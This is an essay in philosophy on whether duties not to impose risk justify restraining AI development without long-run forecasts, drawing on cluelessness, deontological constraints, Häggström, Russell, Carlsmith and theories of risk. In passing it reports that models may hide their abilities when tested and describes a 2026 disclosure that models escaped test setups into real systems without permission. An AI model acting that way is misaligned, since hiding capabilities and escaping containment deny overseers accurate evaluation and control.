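# Duties not to impose risk as a case for restraining AI without long-run forecasts

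## The problem of unforeseeable effects and the idea of a moral constraint

A pause in AI development is a halt or slowdown, voluntary or enforced, in building more capable systems until some condition holds. Some people defend a pause by its consequences, arguing that slower development gives humanity a better chance of a good long future. Others appeal to what people owe one another. They argue that a company building dangerous AI exposes everyone alive to a risk of death without asking them, and that this is wrong however the far future would turn out. Their argument is nonconsequentialist, which means that it rests on a view of right and wrong as depending on more than how good the outcomes are. It especially appeals to people who doubt that we can know the long-run effects of slowing AI. Philosophers discuss this doubt under the name "cluelessness", which means having no adequate grounds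 for judging whether an act's total effects, including remote ones, are better or worse than those of its alternatives.

### How small acts come to have enormous effects

Consequentialists judge acts by their results. In the simplest version, the right act is the one that would have the best consequences over all of time. James Lenman argued in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) that this standard leaves people with almost no idea what to do. One of his examples, quoted in Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, concerns a bandit named Richard in what is now southern Germany, a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. Richard has killed everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, and on a whim he lets her live. Suppose that Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Then Richard's decision to spare her led to the deaths of Hitler's millions of victims. Shiller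 points out that Angie need not be unusual in this respect. Hitler's family tree has about 2^100 places at her generation, vastly more than the number of people then alive, so most people of that era with any descendants in the twentieth century could count Hitler among them.

Acts much less dramatic than killing or sparing someone can have unforeseeable effects in the same way. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The helper and the old lady then reach every later point of their journeys at slightly different times. They delay or speed up other people by a few seconds, those people do the same to others, and some of them were going to conceive a child that day. A shift of a few seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child does, including having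 children, then traces back to helping the old lady. Acts that change which people parents later conceive are called identity-affecting, and many ordinary acts probably qualify.

Greaves thinks the effects do not fade over time, because the number of altered identities rises with each generation. G. E. Moore had tentatively suggested in 1903 that they do fade. Nor can we count on the good and bad effects to cancel. Greaves models them as a random walk, in which each remote effect is a step of one unit, up or down with equal probability and independent of the rest. The expected distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 8 units after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000. The effects therefore cancel only in part, and the expected remainder soon far exceeds the value of one safe crossing. So nobody can be much more than 50 per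 cent confident that helping the old lady will turn out for the best.

Shiller disputes this picture. He argues that if the world contains enough genuine chance, routine acts have little effect on the long-run odds, much as putting the three of diamonds on top of the deck before a fair shuffle leaves the odds of every later draw unchanged. Richard's mercy may have raised the probability of Hitler's birth without much altering the probability that somebody like Hitler would come along. This argument depends on whether the laws of nature are chancy, which remains unclear. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues more radically that there is no fact about which children people would have conceived if the helper had gone to the pub instead, and so no fact about which act would have had the better consequences. Whoever is right, a person deciding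 what to do has only probabilities to rely on.

### When the unknowns cancel, and when they do not

Many consequentialists already rank acts by expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given what the agent knows. Greaves argues that in cases like the old lady's, the remote effects cancel out in this calculation. Let E1 be a future with a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century and E2 a future without one. Any causal story in which helping leads to E1 and walking on leads to E2 has an equally plausible counterpart in which the effects are reversed, so the agent should give both stories the same probability, p. If V is value, the first story adds p × [V(E1) − V(E2)] to the difference in expected value between helping and walking on, and the second adds p × [V(E2) − V(E1)]. These sum to zero, leaving only the good of a safe crossing.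 Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless.

Lenman rejected the step from "no more reason to believe either" to "equally probable", which philosophers call the Principle of Indifference. In its unrestricted form, the principle leads to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to draw a book from a shelf, and all you know is that every cover has a single colour. If you divide the possibilities into red and not red, the probability of red is one half; if you divide them into n colours, it is 1/n. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. We use narrower forms of it whenever we treat an unfamiliar coin as fair, and medical statisticians use them when they start from a "flat" prior, which favours no hypothesis before the data arrive. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, concedes that the principle has no independent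 defence but argues that practical rationality requires it. This is not a proof, but a consistent sceptic would also have to stop trusting the probabilities behind a doctor's diagnosis, which few people are willing to do.

Other choices lack the mirror-image structure. In what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would systematically tend to be better than those of its alternative, there are reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Her example is a donation for bednets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of later populations, partly because the survivors have children and partly because lower child mortality affects how many children other parents have. There are reasonable arguments that a larger population would be good and reasonable arguments that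 it would be bad, and the effect could be larger than the benefit to the children themselves. Treating the two possibilities as equally likely doesn't help, because the arguments that the world has too many people are not mirror images of the arguments that it has too few. Greaves tentatively models the resulting state of mind as a set of probability assignments, all compatible with the evidence, that disagree about which act has the higher expected value.

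Greaves notes that large decisions of government policy often have this structure. A pause in AI is a likely example. Suppose one country stops its companies from training more powerful systems for five years. Safety researchers gain time to learn how to control such systems, which makes a good long future more likely. But a less careful developer abroad may take the lead, which would make that future less likely. Assume that the possible gain and the possible loss are equally large and that exactly one of them will occur. Someone who puts 60 per cent on the gain should then favour the pause, and someone who puts 40 per cent on it should oppose it. The evidence may exclude neither figure, in which case the pause can't be justified by its long-run value.

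How badly it stalls is disputed. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have a child also meets Greaves's three conditions, yet most people manage such choices without much distress, so Greaves wonders how deep the problem goes. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is more troubling than Greaves believes. Neither position makes all prediction hopeless. Someone who has given up on long-run forecasts, meaning judgments about how an act changes the world over centuries or longer, can still judge that a badly built bridge will probably collapse this winter. If the danger to the people on the bridge were enough to make opening it wrong, we could reach that verdict without a long-run forecast.

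### Driving over one person to reach five

Greaves adds that cluelessness is not a problem for consequentialists alone, since any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. But nonconsequentialists also recognise reasons that do not depend on adding up all of an act's consequences. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) restates Philippa Foot's case Rescue, which illustrates such a reason. A driver is hurrying in a jeep to a beach where the incoming tide threatens five people. Only a narrow, rocky path leads there in time, and a person walking on it cannot get out of the way. The driver can save the five only by driving over her and killing her. Most people believe that driving on would be wrong, even though the foreseeable outcome would clearly be better by four lives.

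A constraint is a moral reason against treating people in a certain way that can hold even when the treatment would produce more good overall. Everyday morality includes familiar constraints, such as those against stealing a wallet to give the contents to famine relief or taking one person's organs to save others who need transplants (Preston-Roedder, 2017, *Civic Trust*). Constraints are central to deontology, the best-known form of nonconsequentialism.

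The usual explanation of Rescue starts from the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, the view that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm. The driver who goes on kills one person, while the driver who stops lets five drown. The distinction is not exactly between acting and not acting, since in one of Foot's examples an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance and does not merely allow it to go badly. An act can also count as doing harm even if the harm was not certain, which is important for an argument about risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a poisoner who adds small quantities of poison to a victim's meals. If the victim dies of it, the poisoner has killed her, even though there was a 20 per cent chance that she would survive.

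Foot and later Warren Quinn based the doctrine on rights. A right against interference is in general harder to override than a right to help. Quinn argued that if others could destroy a person's body whenever they would gain more than that person would lose, the body would belong to the community and not to the person. Frances Howard-Snyder finds this unconvincing, because one could defend giving priority to an arbitrarily chosen group of rights just as well. James Rachels attacked the doctrine by comparing a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels saw no moral difference. Quinn replies to such examples that the doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and two acts can be equally vile when neither has any justification. That reading seems right, and it is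 useful here because people who endanger others usually do have a justification to offer.

As Shelly Kagan noticed, however, the distinction between doing and allowing cannot explain Rescue by itself. A driver who keeps going kills one person but also actively rescues five. If giving a benefit counted for as much as inflicting an equal harm, the five rescues would outweigh the killing and the driver should keep going. MacAskill and Mogensen therefore follow Kagan in adding a harm-benefit asymmetry, on which reasons against harming are stronger than reasons for giving an equal benefit. Anyone who accepts this asymmetry has to reject the defence that harming some people is acceptable merely because others gain as much.

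### Whose killing, and how much is at stake

Preston-Roedder explains that a constraint against coercion forbids each of us to coerce people, even when one act of coercion would prevent many more. Such a principle is agent-relative because it gives each agent a separate aim, that of not coercing anyone herself. A principle that required everyone to minimise the total amount of coercion, if necessary by coercing one person to stop others from coercing several, would be agent-neutral.

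Critics find this paradoxical because, if killing is so terrible, it seems right to kill once to prevent five killings. Preston-Roedder concedes that concern for possible victims cannot fully explain the constraint, since minimising harm would serve their interests better on balance. Preston-Roedder argues that observing certain constraints makes a person worthy of trust, so that others can go about their lives near her openly and without fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) notes that one person's agent-relative obligation does not necessarily give anyone else a reason to support what it requires. A company's obligation not to do something therefore does not by itself give a government a reason to stop it.

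Deontologists also disagree about whether a constraint can ever be overridden. Absolutists, as Rawling describes them in *Deontology*, hold that intentionally killing an innocent person is wrong even if nothing else would prevent many more such killings by others. According to Cook (2017), perhaps the most common criticism of this view is that absolutists must let a catastrophe happen whenever only a violation would prevent it. Threshold deontologists avoid this problem by holding that agents may override a constraint once enough is at stake. They can forbid the driver to kill one person to save five and still permit it to save a million. But very large stakes then become relevant again, and if those stakes include the distant future, the forecasts that seemed dispensable may be needed after all.

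In Rescue, the walker's death is certain. Imposing a risk on someone means raising their chance of suffering harm, whether or not the harm happens. This is far more common than causing a certain death, and we tolerate a good deal of it. Preston-Roedder thinks police officers can remain worthy of trust even if they are willing to chase a violent criminal by car, at some danger to bystanders, provided the risk is proportionate to the good they expect to do. A constraint on imposing risk therefore needs a more careful statement than a constraint on killing. It must also account for the case of the old lady at the kerb. If ordinary acts lead to deaths centuries later, a ban on causing harm might forbid nearly everything we do, which MacAskill and Mogensen call the Paralysis Argument. Can a constraint on imposing risk still support restraint in building AI where long-run forecasts fail?

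## The argument that AI developers may not risk everyone's lives

Those who think a constraint on imposing risk supports restraint in building AI usually have an argument like this one in mind. It concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

1. Building superintelligence with present knowledge exposes everyone alive to a substantial chance of death.
2. Exposing people to a substantial chance of death without their consent or an adequate justification wrongs each of them.
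3. AI developers have neither the consent of everyone alive nor an adequate justification.
4. Other people, including governments, may therefore restrain the developers.

None of these statements is about the far future. If a company puts a forty-year-old woman's life at risk, she has the same complaint whether humanity will flourish for a million years if it survives the next few decades or will die out in 2300 whatever anyone does now. So someone with no idea whether a pause would make the next thousand years better or worse could still accept the whole argument.

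Each statement needs a good deal of defence, though. It is unclear how much we must know about AI to say that it might well kill everyone, and whether we can know it without forecasting centuries ahead. If the danger passes and nobody dies, it is hard to say what complaint anyone has. Developers can't get consent from all eight billion people, and they will answer that the expected benefits justify the risk without it. Even if developers do wrong everyone alive, we need a further principle to show that others may stop them.

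The phrase "adequate justification" could also make the argument depend on the far future again. If a splendid life for our distant descendants could justify endangering people now, a developer could appeal to it, and we would again need long-run forecasts. Defenders of the argument therefore have to say that developers owe the justification to the people at risk, and that speculation about the year 3000 could not satisfy those people.

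### The taxi driver and the bridge

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, has given one of the fullest statements of the argument. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to open, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

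Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then about to release the model GPT-5. Both risk a harm far greater than the benefit they hope for. Häggström also lists some differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new AI model causes a catastrophe. The release might do vastly more good than saving five minutes, but it might also kill eight billion people, where the jump would kill four. And the driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the people he may be endangering. Häggström thinks all of these differences make Altman's obligation to hold back even stronger than the driver's.

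That seems right about permission, but less clearly right about the benefits. The taxi case shows only that a gain as trivial as five minutes cannot justify a 1 per cent risk of killing people. If the taxi were carrying medicine that a town across the canal urgently needed, many of us would hesitate to call the jump insane, and AI companies believe they are carrying something like that medicine. Häggström replies in effect that the possible loss is still many orders of magnitude larger than the possible gain. This may be true, but the taxi case doesn't establish it.

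Häggström's reasons for taking the danger seriously are fairly standard. He thinks people could build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and that this may happen soon. Unless developers make sure that the machine's goals match human values, it may acquire different goals and pursue them at our expense. He puts the current risk of extinction well into double-digit percentages and holds that developers bear the burden of showing, before release, that the risk is small.

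He doesn't think their tests can show it. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet in use. A model clever enough to recognise a test can hide its abilities. And a company has to run a model to test it, so some of the danger comes before the results. This last worry looks less theoretical than it did in 2025. In the summer of 2026, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that some of their models had escaped from test setups and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

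Häggström finds one precedent for risking everyone's lives. Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling "further work on the subject highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test in July 1945. In 2023 OpenAI similarly reported that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, said that the risks needed further research, and released the model.

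The first atomic bomb test did not ignite the atmosphere, and physicists now know that it could not have, but Häggström's point is that the people in charge did not know this at the time. The same goes for OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which caused no global catastrophe. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people he endangered on the road. A long run of harmless releases is some evidence that the next will be harmless, but it is weak evidence if each model is more capable than the last. Häggström attributes the good record so far mostly to the models' limits.

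Häggström also explains why he leaves future generations out. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, often argue that extinction would be so terrible because it would prevent all later lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10^16 people could yet live on this planet. On that estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10^16 × 10^−6, or ten billion, lives. Häggström sees much merit in longtermism but has come to regard it as "an impractical detour". He asks why we should argue about people a million years from now when AI threatens to kill you and everyone you love by 2030.

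This reason concerns how best to persuade people. Häggström thinks that an argument that considers the far future and a shorter one that leaves it out lead to the same conclusion, so we may as well use the shorter one. He does not hold that the far future is unknowable, or that we could ignore it if it counted in favour of building AI. Someone moved by cluelessness can't say that the two arguments agree, because she doesn't know which conclusion the longer one supports. She needs the stronger claim that the wrong done to people now is enough to condemn the gamble whatever the far future holds.

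Häggström concludes that it is "morally impermissible" to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill us. Since AI companies have strong incentives to ignore a request to stop, he also calls for "fierce regulation", first in the United States and then through binding international agreements. He more or less assumes that governments are entitled to impose this regulation.

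### Russian roulette and a resignation

Other versions of the argument are much shorter. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the news agency AFP at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private entities "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune 2026). Players of Russian roulette have presumably agreed to risk their own lives, whereas the companies in Russell's version risk everyone else's. In TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, a summary of a podcast interview, he adds the words "without our permission".

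The Russian roulette comparison shows why counting victims isn't enough, since someone who spins the cylinder, aims at a stranger and pulls the trigger has done something terrible even if the chamber is empty. But like the taxi case, it leaves out the benefits that a developer would cite, because nobody gains anything worth having from Russian roulette. Russell also aims his accusation mainly at governments. NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* describes him as placing the onus on world leaders, who can act collectively.

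The philosopher Émile Torres focuses mainly on consent. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of talking about respect for democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. One can make this complaint without thinking extinction likely. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) professed to be quite sceptical of the "AI doomer" position. Companies can also impose lesser dangers on people who never agreed to them, though smaller dangers could justify only less drastic restraint.

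Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* offers a thought experiment. The narrator discovers that a neighbour in the same apartment building is experimenting with highly explosive compounds and may be one small accident away from killing dozens of residents. The narrator calls the police, who confiscate the equipment and take the man in for questioning. Hardly anyone would object, and nobody would first ask how the explosion would affect people centuries from now. The AI case is harder in at least one respect, because the police have authority over every flat in the building, but no one has similar authority over every country that could build superintelligence.

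The accusation reached its largest audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote in a series of posts on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. MPR News says the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon said Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but feel they must get there first because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. He called joining such a race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" and suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI models.

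Coxon objects partly to who is deciding. He also thinks that rushing to make superintelligence safe would require extraordinary confidence that no better path is available, which leaves open that the gamble could be acceptable if every alternative were worse. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), supported him on the size of the danger. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger also put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports this estimate but rejects the fear behind it, and worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

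Some critics think they can condemn the companies without settling that disagreement. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models could become superintelligent and threaten humanity on their own, but he is angry that companies which do believe in the threat keep building. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states the same view. In this version of the argument, blame depends on what developers believe, just as a man who fires what he thinks is a loaded gun at a stranger deserves severe blame even if somebody had removed the bullets.

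But someone can be blameworthy without putting anyone in danger. If the gun is empty, the stranger is safe, and the best reason to restrain the man is that he may later find a loaded one. To justify stopping AI development by law, we need evidence that the technology is dangerous, and the developers' fears are only part of that evidence. Newport's version therefore can't replace the argument's first premise, although it makes it harder for companies that share the fear to plead ignorance.

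### Joining the company anyway

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much of the argument but still took a job at Anthropic. His November 2025 essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains that he was leaving a grant-making organisation to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and said that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in such a disaster. He wrote that no private company should have the power to put everyone alive at this kind of risk.

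Carlsmith objects to the power itself as well as its use. If someone keeps a gun pointed at your head, you have grounds for complaint even if he promises to be careful and never fires. Handing the project to a state wouldn't remove the objection. Carlsmith adds that ideally no single government or multilateral project would be in this position, though he is less sure that this is feasible if anyone builds superintelligence at all.

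He also denies that the direct benefits of advanced AI, such as medical and economic progress, currently justify developing superintelligence. He thinks even people who are entirely selfish or care only about the near term would probably do better if developers waited at least a few years and used the time to learn how to make such systems safe. If he is right, developers lack a good justification even when we count only the interests of people alive today. Someone who distrusts long-run forecasts can therefore use this argument, though it depends on a judgment about how much a few years of safety research would achieve.

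The only viable justification he sees is that somebody else may build superintelligence anyway. He would prefer that countries and companies coordinate so that nobody builds it until we understand far better how to do so safely. Without such coordination, he doesn't think it follows that Anthropic should shut down on its own. He tentatively judges that the company does more good than harm in expectation, and that it is permissible for some people to work there to make AI safer even if it does not.

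One reader commented that the post reads like a full justification for not taking the job. Taking it while holding the post's view is at least not a contradiction, since a person can believe that private armies should not exist and still serve in one as a medic. How comfortable that position is depends on why one thinks building superintelligence is wrong. If the only problem is that the total risk is too high, lowering it from inside is a natural response. But if each developer wrongs each person it endangers, the excuse that a rival would do the same looks weaker, just as a hired killer cannot defend himself by pointing out that somebody else would have taken the contract.

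### The right to life in international law

Lawyers have their own version of the argument, in which the duty falls on states from the beginning. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) combine the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, with the human right to life. Under the precautionary principle, when an activity might cause serious and irreversible harm, states should not postpone preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain. The right to life forbids states to take life arbitrarily and also obliges them to take active steps to protect it. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law. If so, the duty to protect life extends to threats that nobody has yet proved, and states must regulate AI to reduce the possible risk of extinction.

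They think existing rules fall well short of this. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI do not directly address extinction, and in 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have set safety rules for the most advanced models.

In the legal version, the government itself has a duty to the people whose lives are at stake, so the argument does not have to show that a company's duty gives the government a right to intervene. The argument also relies on a weaker factual claim. Druzin and colleagues note that most experts who warn of extinction say that the risk is unclear and therefore cannot be dismissed, not that extinction is highly probable.

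This makes the factual claim easier to defend but harder to base a duty on. Häggström points out that almost anything, even crossing the street, has some tiny chance of leading to catastrophe. A merely possible threat therefore can't oblige states to act in every case. Precaution also applies to regulation itself. If advanced AI might stop a deadly pandemic, delaying it could cause irreversible harm too. A duty to regulate doesn't by itself require a state to halt AI development. A state could claim to have met the duty by requiring safety tests, which Häggström thinks are inadequate. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle, so their conclusion is better read as a proposal for what the law should require than as a settled account of what it requires now.

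### Expected deaths and wrongs to each person

Many of these writers make two different arguments at once, one about the expected number of deaths across the whole population and the other about whether each person has consented to the risk. Häggström calculates that if GPT-5 had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He takes this figure seriously but not as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses. A page later he discusses consent.

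A one-in-a-million risk of death for each of eight billion people adds up to 8,000 expected deaths, while a factory that exposes a village of 100 people to a 10 per cent risk of death causes only ten expected deaths. Someone who counts deaths should therefore worry more about the first case. Someone who asks how badly each person is treated should worry more about the factory, because every villager has a very serious complaint and each of the eight billion has only a weak one. AI looks alarming on both approaches only if the risk to each person is substantial, which is why the first premise includes that condition.

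Benefits also count differently in the two arguments. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, or 80 million expected deaths, and its medical discoveries would save 100 million lives in expectation. The count of lives then favours building it. Anyone who accepts the harm-benefit asymmetry can still object, as most people do in Foot's Rescue. The objection is less straightforward here because the discoveries would save many of the people put at risk.

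Russell's complaint about Russian roulette and Torres's complaint about consent are mostly about how companies treat each person. Carlsmith appeals both to how bad the outcome would be, when he speaks of destroying humanity's entire future, and to what people may demand of one another, when he says that no company should hold such power over everyone. Druzin and colleagues start from an individual right, but they also rely on the size of the possible catastrophe to explain why uncertainty is no excuse.

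Mixing the two arguments is harmless for most purposes, since both are reasons against reckless development, but it creates a problem for someone who wants to avoid long-run forecasts. If expected deaths make an act wrong because outcomes matter, there is no obvious reason to count only the deaths of people now alive. Deaths in 2300 matter too, and so do lives that go better because AI arrived early. Once we include all these outcomes, we may again be unable to tell whether a pause does more good than harm.

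Torres uses the term "equivalence views" for positions on which human extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out. On these views, extinction would not be bad at all if everyone freely decided to have no children. Derek Parfit held the opposite view. He thought the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing everyone is far greater than that between peace and killing 99 per cent, because only the death of everyone ends all future value. Torres sides with the equivalence views, which might seem to help the argument because they remove the largest quantity in the longtermist's sum, the lives that extinction would prevent.

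They don't remove the rest, because if humanity survives, there will be people in 2300, and a pause could affect how much they suffer. An equivalence theorist who judges acts by their total results still has to count that suffering, and may be as clueless about it as anyone else.

Another version of the equivalence view is directly about right and wrong. According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, roughly, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Torres quotes, infers that allowing extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people now. An AI that killed everyone would have such effects, so people alive today could reject a principle that let a company build it knowing it would kill everyone. They could reject it on their own behalf, without adding up deaths or guessing at the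 distant future. But no company expects that its AI is certain to kill everyone, so a contractualist still has to explain what people may reject when a company offers them a chance of death together with a better chance of a longer life.

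## Why exposing someone to a risk can wrong them

A company that gambles with everyone's lives may get lucky, so that nobody dies. Anyone who thinks it has still wronged people must explain how a risk can wrong someone when the harm doesn't happen. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called such risks "pure", and philosophers often discuss them using an example of Russian roulette. A man goes into his sleeping housemate's room, puts one bullet into a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at her head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire. He never does it again, and she never finds out.

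Hardly anyone doubts that he acted wrongly. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives reasons to think that he also infringed the sleeper's rights: no amount of pleasure could justify the game, a bystander could use force to stop it, and a court could punish him for it. Yet the sleeper wakes up uninjured and unafraid, so it is hard to say what he did to her.

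### Risk as a harm in itself

Perhaps being at risk is itself a harm. Many people follow John Stuart Mill in thinking that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. If risk is a harm, their view can explain why others may stop the man with the revolver, and perhaps an AI company too.

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, defends this view by appealing to what people want. Most of us want not to be at risk, and on some theories of well-being, frustrating our desires is bad for us even if we never find out. Stephen Perry objects that people can want almost anything, so a risk would harm only those who happened to mind it. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, thinks a defender of the desire theory can accept this, but raises a different objection. Dan hopes for snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes. He is no better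 off, because he wanted the snow only for the skiing. In the same way, the sleeper wants to avoid the risk of being shot because she wants to avoid being shot. Nobody shoots her, so she is no worse off for having the first desire frustrated.

Bowen also shows that counting risk as a harm gives the wrong totals. Suppose an electric shock is a harm of 100 units, and one victim has a 50 per cent chance of receiving it and another a 25 per cent chance. If exposure is a harm in proportion to the probability of the shock, they suffer 50 and 25 units whether or not the shock occurs. If both then receive the shock, their totals are 150 and 125, although they seem to have suffered equally. Finkelstein replies that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so both totals are 100. But then the shock itself makes the first victim worse off by only 50 units and the second by 75, which is just as odd. Bowen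 concludes that risk is either never a harm or a harm only in a small range of cases. He can still say that whoever gave the shocks wronged the first victim more.

### Traps and safe options

In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), Oberdiek argues that exposing someone to a risk can damage her freedom to run her own life. If someone lays a trap on a path, walkers who go another way suffer no injury, but they have lost the option of using that path safely. Oberdiek follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that people are autonomous only if they have an adequate range of worthwhile options, which imposing a risk can narrow. He concedes that it doesn't always do so, since a trap in a remote forest makes no difference to someone who spends her working life in a city.

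This explanation fits a minefield better than it fits the sleeper. She isn't choosing anything when the man pulls the trigger, and it is hard to name an option that he takes away. She would have lost all her later choices if the gun had fired, but it didn't, and Bowen argues that her choices the next day are as free as they would have been anyway, so the man risked destroying her autonomy but did not reduce it. Bowen adds that the game would plainly matter morally if the man had aimed at a baby, who has no autonomy to lose. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, also finds Oberdiek's explanation of how risk reduces autonomy unconvincing.

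### Power over another person's safety

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) focuses more on the person who imposes the risk. It begins with a real case from 2018, when residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One resident, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake". His wife complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in the test.

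Maheshwari and Nyholm think these are complaints about domination. On Philip Pettit's account, one person dominates another when he can interfere with her choices at will and with impunity. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start at any time. Someone who decides whether other people will be safe, and answers to nobody, has a similar power over them.

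This explains much of what is disturbing about the game of roulette. Whether the sleeping woman lives through the night depends on the whim of a man with a gun, even if the gun doesn't fire. But Pettit meant his theory for relations between adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm admit that it doesn't obviously apply to a man who plays the game on a sleeping dog, and they suggest that imposing a risk may be wrong for several reasons. If so, domination is probably only part of what makes it wrong to play the game on the woman, since whatever makes it wrong to aim at the dog presumably also makes it wrong to aim at her.

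### Doubts about a right against risk

Some philosophers deny that the man has wronged the sleeper. According to Bowen, Thomson saw the appeal of a right not to be put at risk but thought that we have no such right. On this view, the sleeper has a right that the man not kill her, and he doesn't infringe it because he doesn't kill her. A sceptic can still call his conduct atrocious and allow a bystander to grab the gun, because at that moment he may be about to kill someone. The sceptic denies only that the sleeper has a complaint of her own once the danger has passed. Perry's criticism is narrower, because one can doubt that risk is a harm and still believe in a right against it.

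Bowen holds that risk is not a harm, but that each of us owes it to others not to expose them to it. This seems the most natural account of how playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person wrongs the sleeper, although it doesn't explain why we have the duty. Preston-Roedder's idea that constraints make people worthy of trust may help explain it. Nobody could safely fall asleep near people who felt free to play Russian roulette on them whenever the gun would probably not fire.

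Now suppose that the man's revolver is wired to a bomb that would kill everyone on Earth. The law deals with many accidents by making whoever caused the damage pay for it afterwards, but after this explosion no victim, culprit or court would be left. If only actual harm wrongs people, nobody could ever truthfully say that the man has wronged them, because before the explosion he hasn't yet done so and afterwards everyone is dead. The sceptic's view is still consistent, since ordinary murder victims can't complain either, and she can still tell us to stop him. But the only complaint she can offer people is that he may be about to wrong them.

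The other accounts place the wrong at the time of exposure, when everyone is alive to object. Finkelstein can say that the man has already harmed eight billion people, though if the bomb goes off, that harm no longer counts separately from their deaths. Oberdiek's analogy fits less well, because walkers can go round a trap, while a risk of extinction is the same on every path. He could perhaps reply that the man has made all their options unsafe.

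The idea of domination fits AI risk closely. Maheshwari and Nyholm measure dependence partly by how hard it is to leave. A swimmer can easily change coaches and an office cleaner who leaves may lose her job, but nobody can leave the planet. Domination also explains Carlsmith's complaint that no private company should have such power over everyone alive. But if domination were the whole problem, giving the world's people real control over the gamble would solve it, which might disappoint people who mainly fear dying, since their chance of death could stay the same.

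### Toasters and a hundred thousand revolvers

A right not to be put at risk could forbid far too much. Smith imagines a man making toast, with some chance, perhaps one in billions, that the toaster starts a fire and kills his neighbour. Lighting a stove also carries some chance of killing a neighbour, and driving is much more dangerous. If everyone has an absolute right against every such risk, hardly anyone may do anything. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how likely a rights-violating harm must be for imposing the risk of it to violate the right too.

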